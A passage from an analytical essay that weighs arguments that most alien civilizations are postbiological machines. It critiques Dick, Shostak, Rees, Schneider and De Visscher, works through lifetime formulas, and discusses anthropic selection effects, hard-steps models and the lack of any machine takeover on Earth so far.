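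The only measured value for L comes from humans, who have used radio for little more than a century. Dick thought that some part of our civilization would survive even a nuclear world war. An asteroid or comet impact large enough to cause a collapse might occur every 300,000 years or so, and one like the impact that killed the dinosaurs every few tens of millions of years. If civilizations cannot overcome such disasters, L is between 100 years and tens of millions of years. If they can, perhaps by settling in space, L could reach billions of years.

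The third premise has the most evidence behind it. The capacity of the human brain has not changed in 100,000 years, while people went from the first computers to the internet in a few decades. Dick thought AI might come to matter more than any other technology, because biotechnology would be a step toward it, nanotechnology would help build it, and space travel would spread it. He then related a civilization's lifetime to the stage it would have reached and to the chances of finding it by radio.

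| Lifetime (years) | Stage | Effect on searches |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | Biological | Civilizations are scarce but near our level, so radio searches could work |
| 100 to 1,000 | Hybrid of machine and living tissue | Searchers need a mixture of methods |
| Over 1,000 | Postbiological | Direct radio contact is unlikely |

Dick counted these years from the arrival of electronic computers. By that count, our civilization is about 80 years old and near the end of the first stage.

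If the biological stage lasts about 1,000 years and the machines that follow last a billion, only one civilization in a million is biological at any time. Dick's estimate here uses the top of his range for L, the average lifetime of a civilization. If disasters cut that lifetime to ten million years, one in 10,000 would be biological, still a tiny minority.

### The Intelligence Principle

Rapid cultural change need not lead to thinking machines. A civilization could put its effort into art, or into staying as it is. To connect the two, Dick proposed what he called the Intelligence Principle, which holds that the drive to preserve and improve knowledge and intelligence is the main force behind cultural change. "To the extent intelligence can be improved," he wrote, "it will be improved". He argued that a society able to make itself more intelligent, by genetic engineering or by AI, would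 do so or suffer for its failure. He cited as evidence the value that people and governments place on education and information, and the success of *Homo sapiens* in outcompeting other human species.

This argument relies on competition. A society with dangerous rivals has a strong reason to adopt whatever makes it more intelligent, but a planet with a single government has much less reason to. The principle also concerns intelligence and does not settle who has control. A society could use AI to add to its knowledge for a million years and still be able to switch it off, without violating the principle.

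Dick knew that people might refuse. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama had argued in 2002 that governments should regulate biotechnology to protect human nature. Dick replied that such objections might weaken over the longer term, and arithmetic gives him some support. If a ban on advanced AI has a 99.9% chance of surviving each year, it has a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and almost no chance of lasting 10,000. A ban could be much more likely to last if the yearly risk fell as the society got better at enforcing it.

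Dick acknowledged the weakest point himself. Scholars have no accepted theory of how cultures evolve, and he doubted that such a theory could predict even our own culture's future. Without one, he wrote, we are "reduced at present to the extrapolation of current trends", together with a few general ideas about evolution. He had in mind the trends described by Moravec and Kurzweil, whose forecasts reached about a century ahead, and he extended them to a thousand years and then to the whole universe. His conclusion was more cautious than his one-in-a-million figure suggests, since he called a postbiological universe a real possibility, "perhaps amounting to probability".

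Researchers still use the principle. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (Curtis, Adams and colleagues, 2026), which Dick co-wrote, describes a meeting of about 25 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The participants discussed how astronomers might detect enormous machine minds that draw their power from the hot gas around black holes, and explored the hypothesis that such minds might be an inevitable result of biological evolution "at least somewhere in the universe". This claim is far weaker than Dick's, since one example in billions of galaxies would make it true.

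### From radio to thinking machines

Seth Shostak, an astronomer at the SETI Institute, reaches a similar conclusion from how soon computers followed radio. "By 1900 you had radio; by 1945 you had computers," he says in Popular Science's *Our first contact with aliens might be with their robots*. In *The true nature of aliens* (2017), he expects general-purpose AI to follow within a century or two of radio transmitters and lasers. A civilization would then be biological for only a few hundred years after it became detectable. Astronomers who look only for living beings would therefore be chasing "a very short-lived prey", a phrase reported in *SETI may be looking in the wrong places* (Edwards, 2010).

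Computers followed radio so closely because both relied on vacuum tubes. Engineers developed the tubes to detect and amplify radio signals, and early electronic computers contained thousands of them. A species that builds good radios may therefore already have the parts for a simple computer. Nothing comparable links a simple computer to a machine that can govern a planet, and no one on Earth has built such a machine yet.

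Shostak gives the rest of his reasoning in an essay in the SETI Institute's *The True Nature of Aliens*, a collection of papers from a 2015 symposium. He argues that AI would design its own improvements, so it would soon surpass biological minds, even enhanced ones. It would also repair itself and so last indefinitely. He concludes that machines will be the dominant intelligence in any society that has advanced even slightly beyond the ability to send signals into space, provided that "our own example can be taken as typical".

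Machines that can repair wear would not necessarily last indefinitely, because a population of them could still destroy itself in a war or copy a disastrous programming error into all its members. Shostak also assumes that the machines will want to survive, on the grounds that otherwise we could not find any now. That assumption is sensible for planning a search, which can only find machines that have survived, but it is not evidence that most machines survive.

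Gale, Wandel and Hill (2019), in *Will recent advances in AI result in a paradigm shift in Astrobiology*, begin with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. They cite Kurzweil, who extrapolates this trend to predict that computers will overtake the human brain around 2050. Other civilizations have probably had longer to develop than ours, so they might have passed that point long ago.

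Two observations in the letter weaken its extrapolation. Gale and colleagues concede that Moore's law has probably reached its limit, because engineers cannot insulate transistors that are only a few nanometers across, and they rely on quantum computers to continue the growth. They also note that brain size is a poor guide to intelligence, since elephants have more than twice as many neurons as people, while bees navigate, communicate and build hives with about a million. They conclude that programming matters at least as much as capacity, in which case transistor counts cannot show when machines will overtake people.

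The forecast for Earth has held up better than the reasoning behind it. AI has advanced very quickly since 2019, but the progress came from training large neural networks on ordinary chips, not from quantum computers. This success does little to support the separate inference about other planets. The phrase "might have passed" expresses only a possibility, and a longer history makes an event likely only if some persistent cause favors it. Garrett goes further, calling it reasonable to assume that any existing extraterrestrial intelligence has already made the transition.

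### A brief organic phase

The British astrophysicist Martin Rees focuses more on how long machines would last than on when they would take over. In *Why Alien Life Will Be Robotic* (Nautilus, 2015), he expects machines to overtake people within another century or two and then keep evolving for billions of years. Life on other planets is unlikely to be at the same stage as life on Earth. A planet that lags behind Earth would have no technology to detect, while life on a planet orbiting a much older star could have had a head start of a billion years or more. Astronomers would therefore have to be very lucky to observe a civilization during the "brief sliver of time" in which it was still organic.

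Rees expects people to disagree about the speed of the change but not about its direction. *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, his Scientific American article with the astrophysicist Mario Livio, gives the main reason. Chemistry and metabolism limit the size and processing power of a living brain, and human brains may already be near the limit. Electronic computers have no such limit. This is a strong reason to expect a machine to surpass any individual brain eventually, but a weaker reason to expect machines to surpass a whole civilization of people who share knowledge and use computers as tools.

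The philosopher Susan Schneider combines these ideas in her paper for the SETI Institute collection. She argues that civilizations change from biology to AI within a few hundred years of becoming able to contact others, and that most are much older than ours, so they have had time to become superintelligent. Their minds probably run on something like silicon, because neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, some ten million times slower than a microprocessor. The brain partly compensates by doing many things at once, but mental work that requires attention is still slow and happens one step at a time.

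Some of Schneider's claims are easier to defend than the claim that most civilizations are machine. She suggests that even if most are biological, the most intelligent ones may be artificial. That could be true even if only a few civilizations in a thousand had become machines. She also told Popular Science that she worries technological civilizations may not last long, and that her expectation applies to those that do.

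In Nautilus she also counts a living brain as postbiological if engineers have made it superintelligent by purely biological means. A galaxy full of such brains would fit her description even though machines would not dominate it.

### How lifetimes determine the machine share

Dick, Shostak, Rees and Schneider all rely on the same comparison between a short biological phase and a long machine phase. Suppose that r civilizations arise in the galaxy each year, that the biological phase lasts B years on average, and that machines take over in a fraction f of civilizations and then last M years. In a steady state there are r × B biological civilizations and r × f × M machine ones, so:

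machine share = fM / (B + fM)

The birth rate r cancels out, so the share is the same whether life is common or rare. That is why astronomers can make a confident claim about aliens without knowing most of the factors in the Drake equation. The table uses a biological phase of 1,000 years.

| Fraction that turn machine (f) | Length of machine phase (M) | Machine share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 billion years | 99.9999% |
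| 1 in 1,000 | 1 billion years | 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 1 billion years | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 10,000 years | 50% |
| All | 200 years | 17% |

The first row shows Dick's figure of one biological civilization in a million. Because the machine phase is so long, the conclusion holds even if almost any other assumption is badly wrong. If the biological phase lasts 10,000 years instead of 1,000, biological civilizations are still only one in 100,000. Even someone who thinks machines will almost certainly never rule the Earth could accept that most civilizations are machine, as long as the few that turn machine last long enough. But if the machine phase lasts only 200 years, most civilizations are biological even if every one eventually turns machine.

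Nobody has direct evidence about M. If machines face a constant yearly risk of dying out, M is 1 divided by that risk, so a billion-year average requires a yearly risk of one in a billion. Leslie's estimate that our civilization has a 70% chance of lasting another 500 years corresponds to a yearly risk of about 1 in 1,400. If machines faced that risk permanently, M would be about 1,400 years and their share at most 58%. Leslie believed that a civilization that survived the next five centuries could last millions of years, and machines spread over many planets would be hard to destroy all at once. These are good reasons to expect M to exceed 1,400 years, but they do not show that it reaches a billion.

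B also contains a hidden assumption. It averages over all civilizations, including those that never build advanced machines or that keep them under control. If half of all civilizations became machine and half stayed biological, and both kinds lasted a billion years, the machine share would be 50%. The case for a large machine majority therefore requires biological civilizations to be short-lived even when they avoid a takeover. Dick notes that machines tolerate vacuum and radiation better than biological bodies do. But he also says that a billion-year-old civilization might well have learned to leave its star, and he does not limit this to machines.

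The assumption of a steady state is a smaller problem. Kipping argues that the birth rate of civilizations has probably been constant over the past 100 million years or less, since the galaxy hardly changes in that time, but a machine phase of a billion years would be much longer than that. If the first civilizations arose only ten million years ago, no machine phase could yet have lasted longer than ten million years. The machine majority would still be only slightly smaller, with about one civilization in 10,000 biological if all of them turned machine.

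Even if machines make up a large share of civilizations, there may be very few civilizations at any given time. If one civilization arises in the galaxy every ten billion years and its machines last a billion years, the galaxy would contain 0.1 machine civilizations on average, which means it would usually contain none.

Even if most civilizations are machine, astronomers may be more likely to find biological ones, though Rees and Shostak expect the opposite. The formula gives the machine share of detectable civilizations if B and M stand for the time each kind can be detected. Garrett assumes that a technology becomes detectable at a certain level and stops being detectable once it is a million times more advanced, which takes 20 doublings. He estimates that technology doubled every 25 years in the mid-twentieth century, and at that rate a civilization would be detectable for about 500 years.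 Machines that doubled their technology every year would be detectable for only 20 years. If every civilization went through a biological phase at the first rate and a machine phase at the second, only about 4% of detectable civilizations would be machine, even if nearly all existing ones were.

The 4% is only an illustration, because Garrett also lists reasons why machines might stay detectable much longer. They might leave radio beacons running for thousands of years, or build heat-emitting structures around stars. Still, the example shows that Rees's conclusion about what astronomers will find depends on assumptions about both how machines behave and how long they last.

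### De Visscher's simulation

In *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, De Visscher (2020), a chemical engineer at Concordia University in Montreal, tried to estimate the odds with two versions of the Drake equation, one for biological intelligences and one for artificial ones. A computer drew a random value for each factor, calculated the number of each kind of intelligence in the galaxy, and repeated this 100,000 times, so the estimate did not depend on a single choice of values.

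Most of the ranges came from *Dissolving the Fermi paradox* (2018), by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord. For most factors, each tenfold interval was equally likely, so a value between 0.01 and 0.1 came up as often as one between 0.1 and 1.

| Factor | Values drawn |
|---|---|
| R* | 1 to 100 a year |
| fp and ne | 0.1 to 1 each |
| fl | Median 0.126, with a tenth of values below 0.00001 |
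| fi | 0.001 to 1 |
| fc, biological | 0.01 to 1 |
| fc, artificial | 0.0001 to 1 |

The range for artificial intelligence goes lower because a species has to complete an extra step, which De Visscher assumed to be as hard as developing interstellar communication. Lifetimes ran from 100 years to ten billion years in most cases, and the three scenarios differed only in how he distributed those lifetimes. The last three columns of the next table show how often the galaxy ended up in each category.

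| Scenario | Median lifetime, biological | Median lifetime, artificial | Artificial | Biological | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 1,000 years | 1 million years | 48.2% | 15.7% | 36.1% |
| Long-lived biology | 1 million years | 1 million years | 48.0% | 29.1% | 22.9% |
| Very long-lived AI | 1,000 years | 100 million years | 75.0% | 3.4% | 21.6% |

For the visible universe, the artificial category prevailed more than 99% of the time in all three scenarios. De Visscher concluded that the prevalence of AI was very robust despite enormous uncertainty about the numbers.

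The result depends heavily on how he sorted the outcomes. He classed a galaxy as artificial if the calculated number of artificial intelligences was above one, however many biological ones it also had. He classed it as biological only if it had more than one biological intelligence and at most one artificial one.

In the base case, the two kinds are about equally common, with medians of 0.68 artificial intelligences and 0.46 biological ones, yet the galaxy counts as artificial three times as often as it counts as biological. In the second scenario, the median number of biological intelligences rises to 68, while the inputs for artificial ones stay the same. Biological intelligences are then about 100 times as common as artificial ones, but the galaxy still counts as artificial in 48% of runs and as biological in only 29%.

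The published figures show what would happen if biology won every tie instead. The median in the second scenario is 68, so more than half of the runs must contain more than one biological intelligence. Biology would therefore take more than 50% of the runs, and AI would get at most 27%. In the base case, more than 99% of runs have enough biological intelligences to pass De Visscher's threshold for the universe, so the universe would be biological more than 99% of the time. AI's reported 99.5% arises mostly because a universe with billions of galaxies nearly always contains both kinds of intelligence.

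De Visscher also tested the conclusion with other inputs. When he made habitable planets much rarer, the galaxy was artificial in 25% of runs and biological in 13%. When he made the origin of life extremely unlikely, those figures fell to 3.5% and 1.5%, and the galaxy was empty in about 95% of runs. He applied the same rule each time, so these tests cannot show how much the rule matters.

De Visscher defends the rule by arguing that machines would spread faster than living beings. He imagines a species that sends out a self-copying AI to find planets and make them habitable. To protect itself from exploding stars, the AI would travel at a significant fraction of the speed of light and set up copies of itself, possibly tens of thousands of light-years away. It would then explore the space between them. It would soon be everywhere, while living civilizations remained sparse. He calls this part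 of his paper "speculative at best".

The galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across, so a probe moving at a tenth of the speed of light could cross it in a million years, the median lifetime of AI in two of the scenarios. Speed is therefore a smaller difficulty than the Drake equation's lack of a factor for travel. The equation covers only how often civilizations arise and how long they last. A quarter of the AI lifetimes drawn in those scenarios are shorter than 10,000 years, too short to cross more than a tenth of the galaxy even at the speed of light. Short-lived AI passes the threshold less often, but when it does, the rule still assigns it the whole galaxy.

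The rule also assumes that machines want to expand. Rees and Livio agree that most aliens are probably machines, but they suggest in Scientific American that machines which did not evolve by natural selection need not be aggressive or expansionist, and might spend a billion years in quiet contemplation. If machines don't expand, a tie between artificial and biological intelligences gives no reason to call a galaxy artificial, and the base case supports only the conclusion that the two are about equally common.

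## What can the history of one planet tell us?

The fifth step of the argument uses Earth as a guide to other worlds. The claim that machines already rule older planets is true only if intelligence evolved on some of those planets and then built machines that took over. Earth is one example of a planet where intelligence evolved, but machines have not taken over here.

### Carter's selection effect

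The single example is also weaker evidence than it looks. The physicist Brandon Carter pointed out in 1983 that anyone who asks how common life is must already live on a planet where life and intelligence arose. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because observers can see only some of the possible evidence. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) note in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that even if only one life-bearing planet in 10^1000 produced human-level intelligence, every civilization that evolved would still find that evolution had succeeded on its own planet.

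A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose an astronomer has no idea what fraction p of Earth-like planets produce intelligence, and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The average is then 1/2. If the astronomer picks a planet at random and finds intelligence there, high values of p become more likely, because the chance of that discovery is p. The probability density changes from 1 to 2p, and the new average is:

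∫₀¹ p × 2p dp = 2/3

But nobody picked Earth at random. Observers will find intelligence on their home planet for any p above zero. The density therefore stays at 1 and the average at 1/2.

The starting assumption matters more than the evidence here. Treating every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely is a strong assumption, because it implies only a one-in-a-million chance that p is below one in a million. An astronomer could instead treat every tenfold interval between 10⁻²² and 1 as equally likely. The chance that p is below one in a million would then be 73%, before any evidence came in.

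### Life's early start

Earth had oceans about 4.4 billion years ago, and the oldest undisputed fossils are nearly 3.5 billion years old. Life therefore began in the first fifth of the period in which Earth can support complex life. Many scientists have taken this as a sign that life starts easily.

The selection effect weakens this evidence too. If intelligence needs several billion years to evolve, only planets where life began early will have anyone to notice the fact. Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, calculated how much evidence remains. They treated the origin of life as a random event with a constant chance per year, and compared how well a very high rate and a very low one predict the early start. The high rate does better by a factor of roughly:

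time within which life had to start for us to exist now / time it actually took

On an optimistic reading, life took at most 0.2 billion years and could have taken 3 billion, so the factor is 15. On a conservative reading, the figures are 0.8 and 0.9 billion years, so the factor is 1.1, which is almost no evidence.

Spiegel and Turner then tried several starting assumptions. They concluded that life starts easily if they treated all rates as equally likely, but that it hardly ever starts if they treated all waiting times as equally likely. The dates made almost no difference to either conclusion. When they treated every order of magnitude of the rate as equally likely, the optimistic dates did favor high rates, but still left a 12% chance that life starts less than once per billion years on a planet like the young Earth. Extending the range to lower rates would raise that chance.

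Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, avoided choosing a starting assumption by calculating minimum odds for fast over slow origins of life, whatever time intelligence usually takes. For early dates the formula is:

minimum odds = T / 2t

T is how long Earth can support complex life, about 5.3 billion years, and t is the time from the first oceans to the first evidence of life. The 2 comes from the selection effect. If life and intelligence are both slow to arise, planets where life happens to start early have the most time left to produce observers, so an early start is about twice as likely among planets that have observers.

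The odds have improved as researchers have found signs of older life.

| Evidence of life | Age (billion years) | Minimum odds for a fast origin |
|---|---|---|
| Microfossils in Australia | 3.5 | 2.8 to 1 |
| Layered structures built by microbes in Greenland | 3.7 | 3.8 to 1 |
| Carbon in zircon crystals (disputed) | 4.1 | 8.7 to 1 |
| Estimated date of the last common ancestor of all life | 4.2 | 13 to 1 |

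The odds in the last row, from Kipping (2025), *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, exceed 10 to 1, the threshold statisticians conventionally use for strong evidence. Kipping warns that the date comes from a recent genetic study and may not hold up, and that planets with Earth's early conditions could be extremely rare. The odds also depend on treating fast and slow origins as equally plausible beforehand. A chemist who initially thought a slow origin 1,000 times as likely as a fast one would still think it 77 times as likely.

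Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, reached a similarly cautious conclusion by a different method. They asked how probable it is that a particular person, with all their memories, exists and is the one doing the reasoning. In their simplest model, life began half a billion years after the Earth formed and could have begun at any time in the Sun's ten-billion-year life. The best-fitting rate is two origins of life per billion years, but this rate makes the observed start only about seven times as probable as a rate close to zero does. An early start therefore does not rule out that life is rare.

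By the same method, our existence is evidence only against rates of intelligence so low that there would probably be no observers anywhere. If the universe had a million suitable planets, our existence would rule out a chance of intelligence far below one in a million per planet. The universe probably has many more such planets, so much lower chances remain possible.

A second, independent origin of life would be far better evidence. As Spiegel and Turner point out, we were bound to find life on our own planet, but our existence doesn't require life on Mars or a second origin on Earth. Finding microbes on Mars that are unrelated to life on Earth would support the fifth step more than any further refinement of Earth's dates.

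### Whitmire's objection

In *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, Whitmire (2025) disputes Carter's reasoning, arguing that life on Earth is "old evidence", meaning evidence known before the theory it is supposed to test. Scientists routinely use such evidence. For example, astronomers had measured an oddity in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it, and it still counted in favor of his theory. Whitmire argues that the right question is how probable life on Earth was before it began.

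Whitmire compares this with conception. Suppose a couple has an 85% chance of conceiving in a year without contraception and a 1% chance with it, and that half of couples use contraception. Given that you exist, the chance that your parents were not using it is 0.85/0.86, or about 99%. Your existence is evidence about whether they used contraception, even though it was already certain when you did the calculation.

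Whitmire argues that chemistry sets how long life typically takes to start, while the Sun sets how long a planet stays habitable. Because these times are unrelated, one is probably far longer than the other. If life usually starts quickly, it was almost certain to appear on Earth, but if it usually takes far longer than a planet stays habitable, its chance of appearing here was below one in ten. Starting from even odds between the two cases, life's appearance on Earth raises the probability that it usually starts quickly to above 0.91.

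Whitmire is right that old evidence can count, but the conception example differs from the case of life. Some couples use contraception and others don't, and most children come from couples who weren't using it. Each hypothesis about life, however, applies to every Earth-like planet at once. Suppose that life arises on only one Earth-like planet in a trillion, and that the universe has 10²² such planets. Life would then exist on 10 billion of them, and any inhabitants who used Whitmire's method would wrongly put the odds at a trillion to one that life arises easily. Whitmire could reply that many more observers would be right in a universe where life does arise easily, but philosophers disagree about whether that should count.

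A more modest use of the same idea avoids this objection. Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, count humanity as one observed civilization and ask which theories make even one unlikely. If a theory predicts n civilizations on average, the chance of at least one is 1 − e⁻ⁿ, which is 5% when n is 0.051. They therefore reject theories that predict fewer than 0.051 civilizations in the observable universe at any one time. The equivalent limit for our galaxy is less than one civilization in a trillion such galaxies, so we could easily be alone in ours.

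### Hard steps

The timing of evolution on Earth gives us less reason to expect intelligence on other planets than to expect life. Kipping found odds of 3 to 2 that intelligence would rarely evolve if Earth's history were repeated many times. Carter had argued for a stronger version of this claim in 1983. Intelligence took about 4 billion years to evolve on Earth, which will be habitable for about 5.5 billion years in all. The Sun determines how long Earth stays habitable, and there is no reason for evolution to need a similar amount of time to produce intelligence. The average time needed is therefore probably either much shorter than Earth's habitable period or much longer. If it were much shorter, intelligence should have appeared on Earth long ago. Carter concluded that it is much longer, and that intelligence evolved unusually quickly on Earth by chance.

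In Carter's model, the delay comes from a few "hard steps", each of which would take longer on average than the planet stays habitable. The origin of life and the first complex cells are possible examples. Shulman and Bostrom quote an illustration by the economist Robin Hanson, in which a person has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and we hear only about people who open all five in time. In those cases, the three hardest locks take roughly a quarter of an hour each, as would a lock that took a million years on average.

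The habitable time remaining when people appeared is evidence about how many hard steps evolution needed. If all n hard steps finished within the habitable period, the chance that they finished within the first fraction x of it is xⁿ. People appeared about 80% of the way through Earth's habitable period. The chance of finishing that early is 80% with one hard step, 21% with seven and 1% with 20. Evolution therefore probably didn't need dozens of hard steps, but it could have needed a few, and nobody can tell from the dates how hard they were.

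Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there may have been no hard steps at all. On their account, Earth's surface was at first unsuitable for humans and some of the organisms that had to precede them. Each stage of evolution had to wait for the environment to change, as large animals had to wait for enough oxygen in the air. Changes in the planet would then have set the pace of evolution, which would give Carter's coincidence a different explanation. An innovation that appeared only once could also have been likely, if the first organisms to develop it prevented others from doing so.

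Experiments with bacteria show how hard it can be to tell these explanations apart. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski began growing 12 identical populations of *E. coli*, which normally cannot feed on citrate when oxygen is present. One population evolved this ability after more than 30,000 generations, which made it look like a hard step. In 2016 another laboratory reported that the bacteria could evolve the same ability in fewer than 100 generations under conditions that favored it more strongly.

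If Mills and colleagues are right, intelligence could be common on planets that go through changes similar to Earth's. No one knows how many do, and a planet whose oxygen rose half as fast as Earth's might overheat before animals evolved.

### From evolution to AI

Moravec and others have used evolution to argue that people can build intelligent machines. They reason that if a blind process could produce intelligence, skilled engineers should be able to do it much faster. Shulman and Bostrom noticed that Carter's selection effect weakens this argument as well. Evolution might have needed astronomical luck to produce human brains, and engineers could not count on the same luck.

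We were bound to find that intelligence evolved among our own ancestors, but not that it evolved anywhere else, so other intelligent animals provide evidence free of this selection effect. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses have large nervous systems, good memories and some ability to use tools. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and elephants, whose line separated about 100 million years ago, also became intelligent independently. So evolving a clever animal from one with a simple nervous system probably did not take extraordinary luck.

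This evidence is limited because all these animals inherited nerve cells from the same ancestor, and nerve cells themselves could have been a lucky accident. None of the animals reached human-level intelligence, though that may be partly because the first species to do so took over the planet. The hard-steps model reduces this second problem a little, since it implies that probably at most one hard step occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

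Machines that prove famous theorems have since shown more directly that people can build a powerful form of intelligence, however lucky evolution was. But developers trained those machines on a huge amount of human writing, so the result applies to planets that already have a literate, technological species, and it doesn't show how many such planets there are.

### Eighty years of computers

Life, intelligence and computers have each appeared on Earth, but machine dominance has not, so we have no example of it to study. The only evidence from Earth is about 80 years in which electronic computers have existed and people have stayed in charge.

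Earth's 80 years of computing without a machine takeover do little to show whether optimists or pessimists are right. Suppose machines have a constant chance of taking over each year once a civilization has computers. If the average wait for a takeover is W years, the chance of getting through 80 years without one is e^(−80/W).

| Average wait for machine dominance | Chance of 80 years without it |
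|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.45 |
| 1,000 years | 0.92 |
| It never happens | 1 |

Someone who began by giving each row a one-third chance would now give them 19%, 39% and 42%. The record would have to be 230 years long to favor "never" over a 100-year wait by 10 to 1, and 2,300 years long to favor it over a 1,000-year wait by the same margin.

Assuming a constant chance of takeover makes even this record look more informative than it is. No computer in 1960 could have taken over anything, so the early decades would have passed safely under every theory. Only years when machines could have taken control can test these theories, and there may not have been any yet.

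A forecaster could reply that the evidence from Earth includes the rapid improvement of machines as well as the absence of a takeover. That improvement may justify a confident forecast for Earth, but a forecast for one planet has a limited effect on an estimate for all of them. Return to the astronomer who treats every fraction as equally likely, and let p now be the fraction of technological civilizations that machines come to dominate. A takeover on Earth would raise the average from 1/2 to 2/3. It would count in full, because people can ask the question on planets where machines never take over. If Earth escaped for good, the average would fall to 1/3. With an 80% chance of a takeover here, the estimate is:

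0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6

Even near certainty that machine intelligence will dominate Earth could not raise the estimated probability for another world above two-thirds. A higher estimate requires an argument that whatever drives the change on Earth also operates elsewhere.

### What carries over to other planets

Physical law is the part of Earth's history most likely to hold on other planets. Electronics is faster and tougher than living cells everywhere, so any civilization that builds computers will find that they can outpace its brains at some tasks. In the essay *Imagining the Alien*, the California Institute of Technology astronomer Djorgovski (2025) suggests that only mathematics, physics, chemistry and information theory may be universal. These sciences determine what machines can do, but not who will control them.

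Competition probably occurs on other worlds too, since natural selection should act on living things anywhere. An intelligent species is therefore likely to have ancestors that competed for food and space. But competition among animals does not guarantee competition among companies or armies. A species that lived in one huge colony, as some ants do, might never face a rival that gained an advantage by handing its decisions to machines.

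Human history provides another test, because separate societies sometimes invented the same things. People began farming independently in the Middle East, China, New Guinea, Mexico and the Andes, among other places. People also invented writing independently in Mesopotamia, China and Mexico. The selection effect can explain at most one case of each, since one origin of farming and one of writing would have been enough to produce people like us. The other cases suggest that human societies in the right conditions tend to move toward farming and writing.

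Industry based on fossil fuels began only once, in eighteenth-century Britain, and electronic computing grew out of the industrial economies that followed. This doesn't prove that either was unlikely, because even an almost inevitable invention may happen only once if news of it travels fast. Farming spread so slowly that people in Mexico could invent it thousands of years after people in the Middle East without ever hearing of them. But steam engines and computers spread around the world within decades, which left no time for anyone else to invent them independently.

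The case for convergence is that common problems have few good solutions, so different lineages and societies keep finding the same ones. Eyes evolved many times because light carries useful information everywhere. Calculation is useful everywhere too, and a society that trades, builds and fights has reasons to want machines that calculate. The paleontologist Simon Conway Morris defended a broad version of this view in *Life's Solution* (2003), arguing that something like human intelligence was almost bound to evolve.

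The case for contingency is that small accidents can have permanent effects. The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Wonderful Life* (1989) that if the history of life could run again from an early point, anything like people would be unlikely to appear. Technology depends on accidents as well. Dolphins are intelligent but have no hands, and no animal can smelt metal underwater, so intelligent life on an ocean planet might never build computers. China had printing, gunpowder and a large iron industry by the eleventh century, yet it did not industrialize for another 800 years or more.

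Convergence has more support for the early stages of technological development than for the last stage, machine dominance, which no society has reached. Separate societies on Earth share a species, a climate and a set of crops and ores, so their similar development shows what humans tend to do and is much weaker evidence about other species. As Djorgovski notes, all known cases of convergent evolution took place in a shared terrestrial environment. It is reasonable to expect many technological species to build calculating machines, but whether they then lose control of them depends on their politics and motives, which are the features least likely to be the same everywhere.

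### Astronomers' fears and their aliens

Where evidence is this thin, people may fill the gap with their own concerns. In *SETI, artificial intelligence, and existential projection*, the historian of science Rebecca Charbonneau (2024) argues that scientists working on SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, have done this from the start. She notes that the field began during the Cold War, when many of its founders feared a nuclear war. Frank Drake presented his equation, which includes a factor for how long civilizations last, less than a year before the Cuban missile crisis. At a conference in the Soviet Union in 1971, the astronomer James Elliot proposed that the superpowers explode their combined nuclear arsenals far from Earth, which would have disarmed them and produced X-rays that distant civilizations might detect.

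The proposed searches changed with people's worries. Some astronomers now want to look for industrial pollutants in the atmospheres of distant planets. Charbonneau argues that scientists who are anxious about AI likewise predict they will find it in space, and she cites Dick and Shostak among those who expect this. She concludes that "we know nothing about alien intelligence" or about how any technological society but our own develops.

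Djorgovski finds the same habit over a much longer period. The Greeks imagined gods who looked like Greeks. In the late nineteenth century, a few years after the Suez Canal opened, astronomers thought they could see canals on Mars. When radio was new, Nikola Tesla, Thomas Edison and Guglielmo Marconi each believed they had picked up signals from Mars, though at frequencies that cannot pass through the Earth's upper atmosphere. Djorgovski thinks that AI now attracts the fears people once had about aliens, and calls it "the new Martians". Yet he writes that machine intelligence may have risen elsewhere as it has on Earth, so he does not treat this history as a reason to reject the idea.

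He is right not to, because how people came to believe something doesn't determine whether it is true. Fear of nuclear war led scientists to study how long civilizations last, which would be worth studying even if nobody had been afraid. Concern about pollution suggested a sensible way to search for alien civilizations, because some industrial chemicals would be hard to explain without industry if astronomers found them around another planet. The prediction of machine aliens is also older than the current anxiety. The Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovsky warned in 1965 that creating artificial beings could be a fatal crisis for a civilization.

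The origin of a belief matters when someone offers its popularity as evidence. Suppose that astronomers in a society preoccupied with AI would predict machine aliens 90% of the time whether such aliens were common or did not exist. Their agreement would then be no evidence either way, however many of them agreed, but this would not weaken their arguments. The comparison between a short biological phase and a long machine phase is only as good as its assumptions about how long each phase lasts, whether or not the people who thought of it feared machines.

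## Do the silent sky and our own existence count against machine dominance?

Because the history of one planet is a poor guide to others, some writers have looked for other tests. Astronomers have found no sign of a machine civilization, although the galaxy is old enough for machines to have spread through it many times. The people asking about machine dominance are also living beings, which would be surprising if most minds that ever exist were machines. Both facts seem to count against machine dominance, but how strongly depends on other assumptions.

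### Tipler's probes

In 1975 the astronomer Michael Hart argued that extraterrestrials do not exist because they are not here. He appears to have been the first to publish this argument, according to *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (2016). It is usually named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked in 1950 where everybody was. Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist at Tulane University, turned it into an argument about machines and used his conclusion as the title of a Physics Today article, *Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist* (1981).

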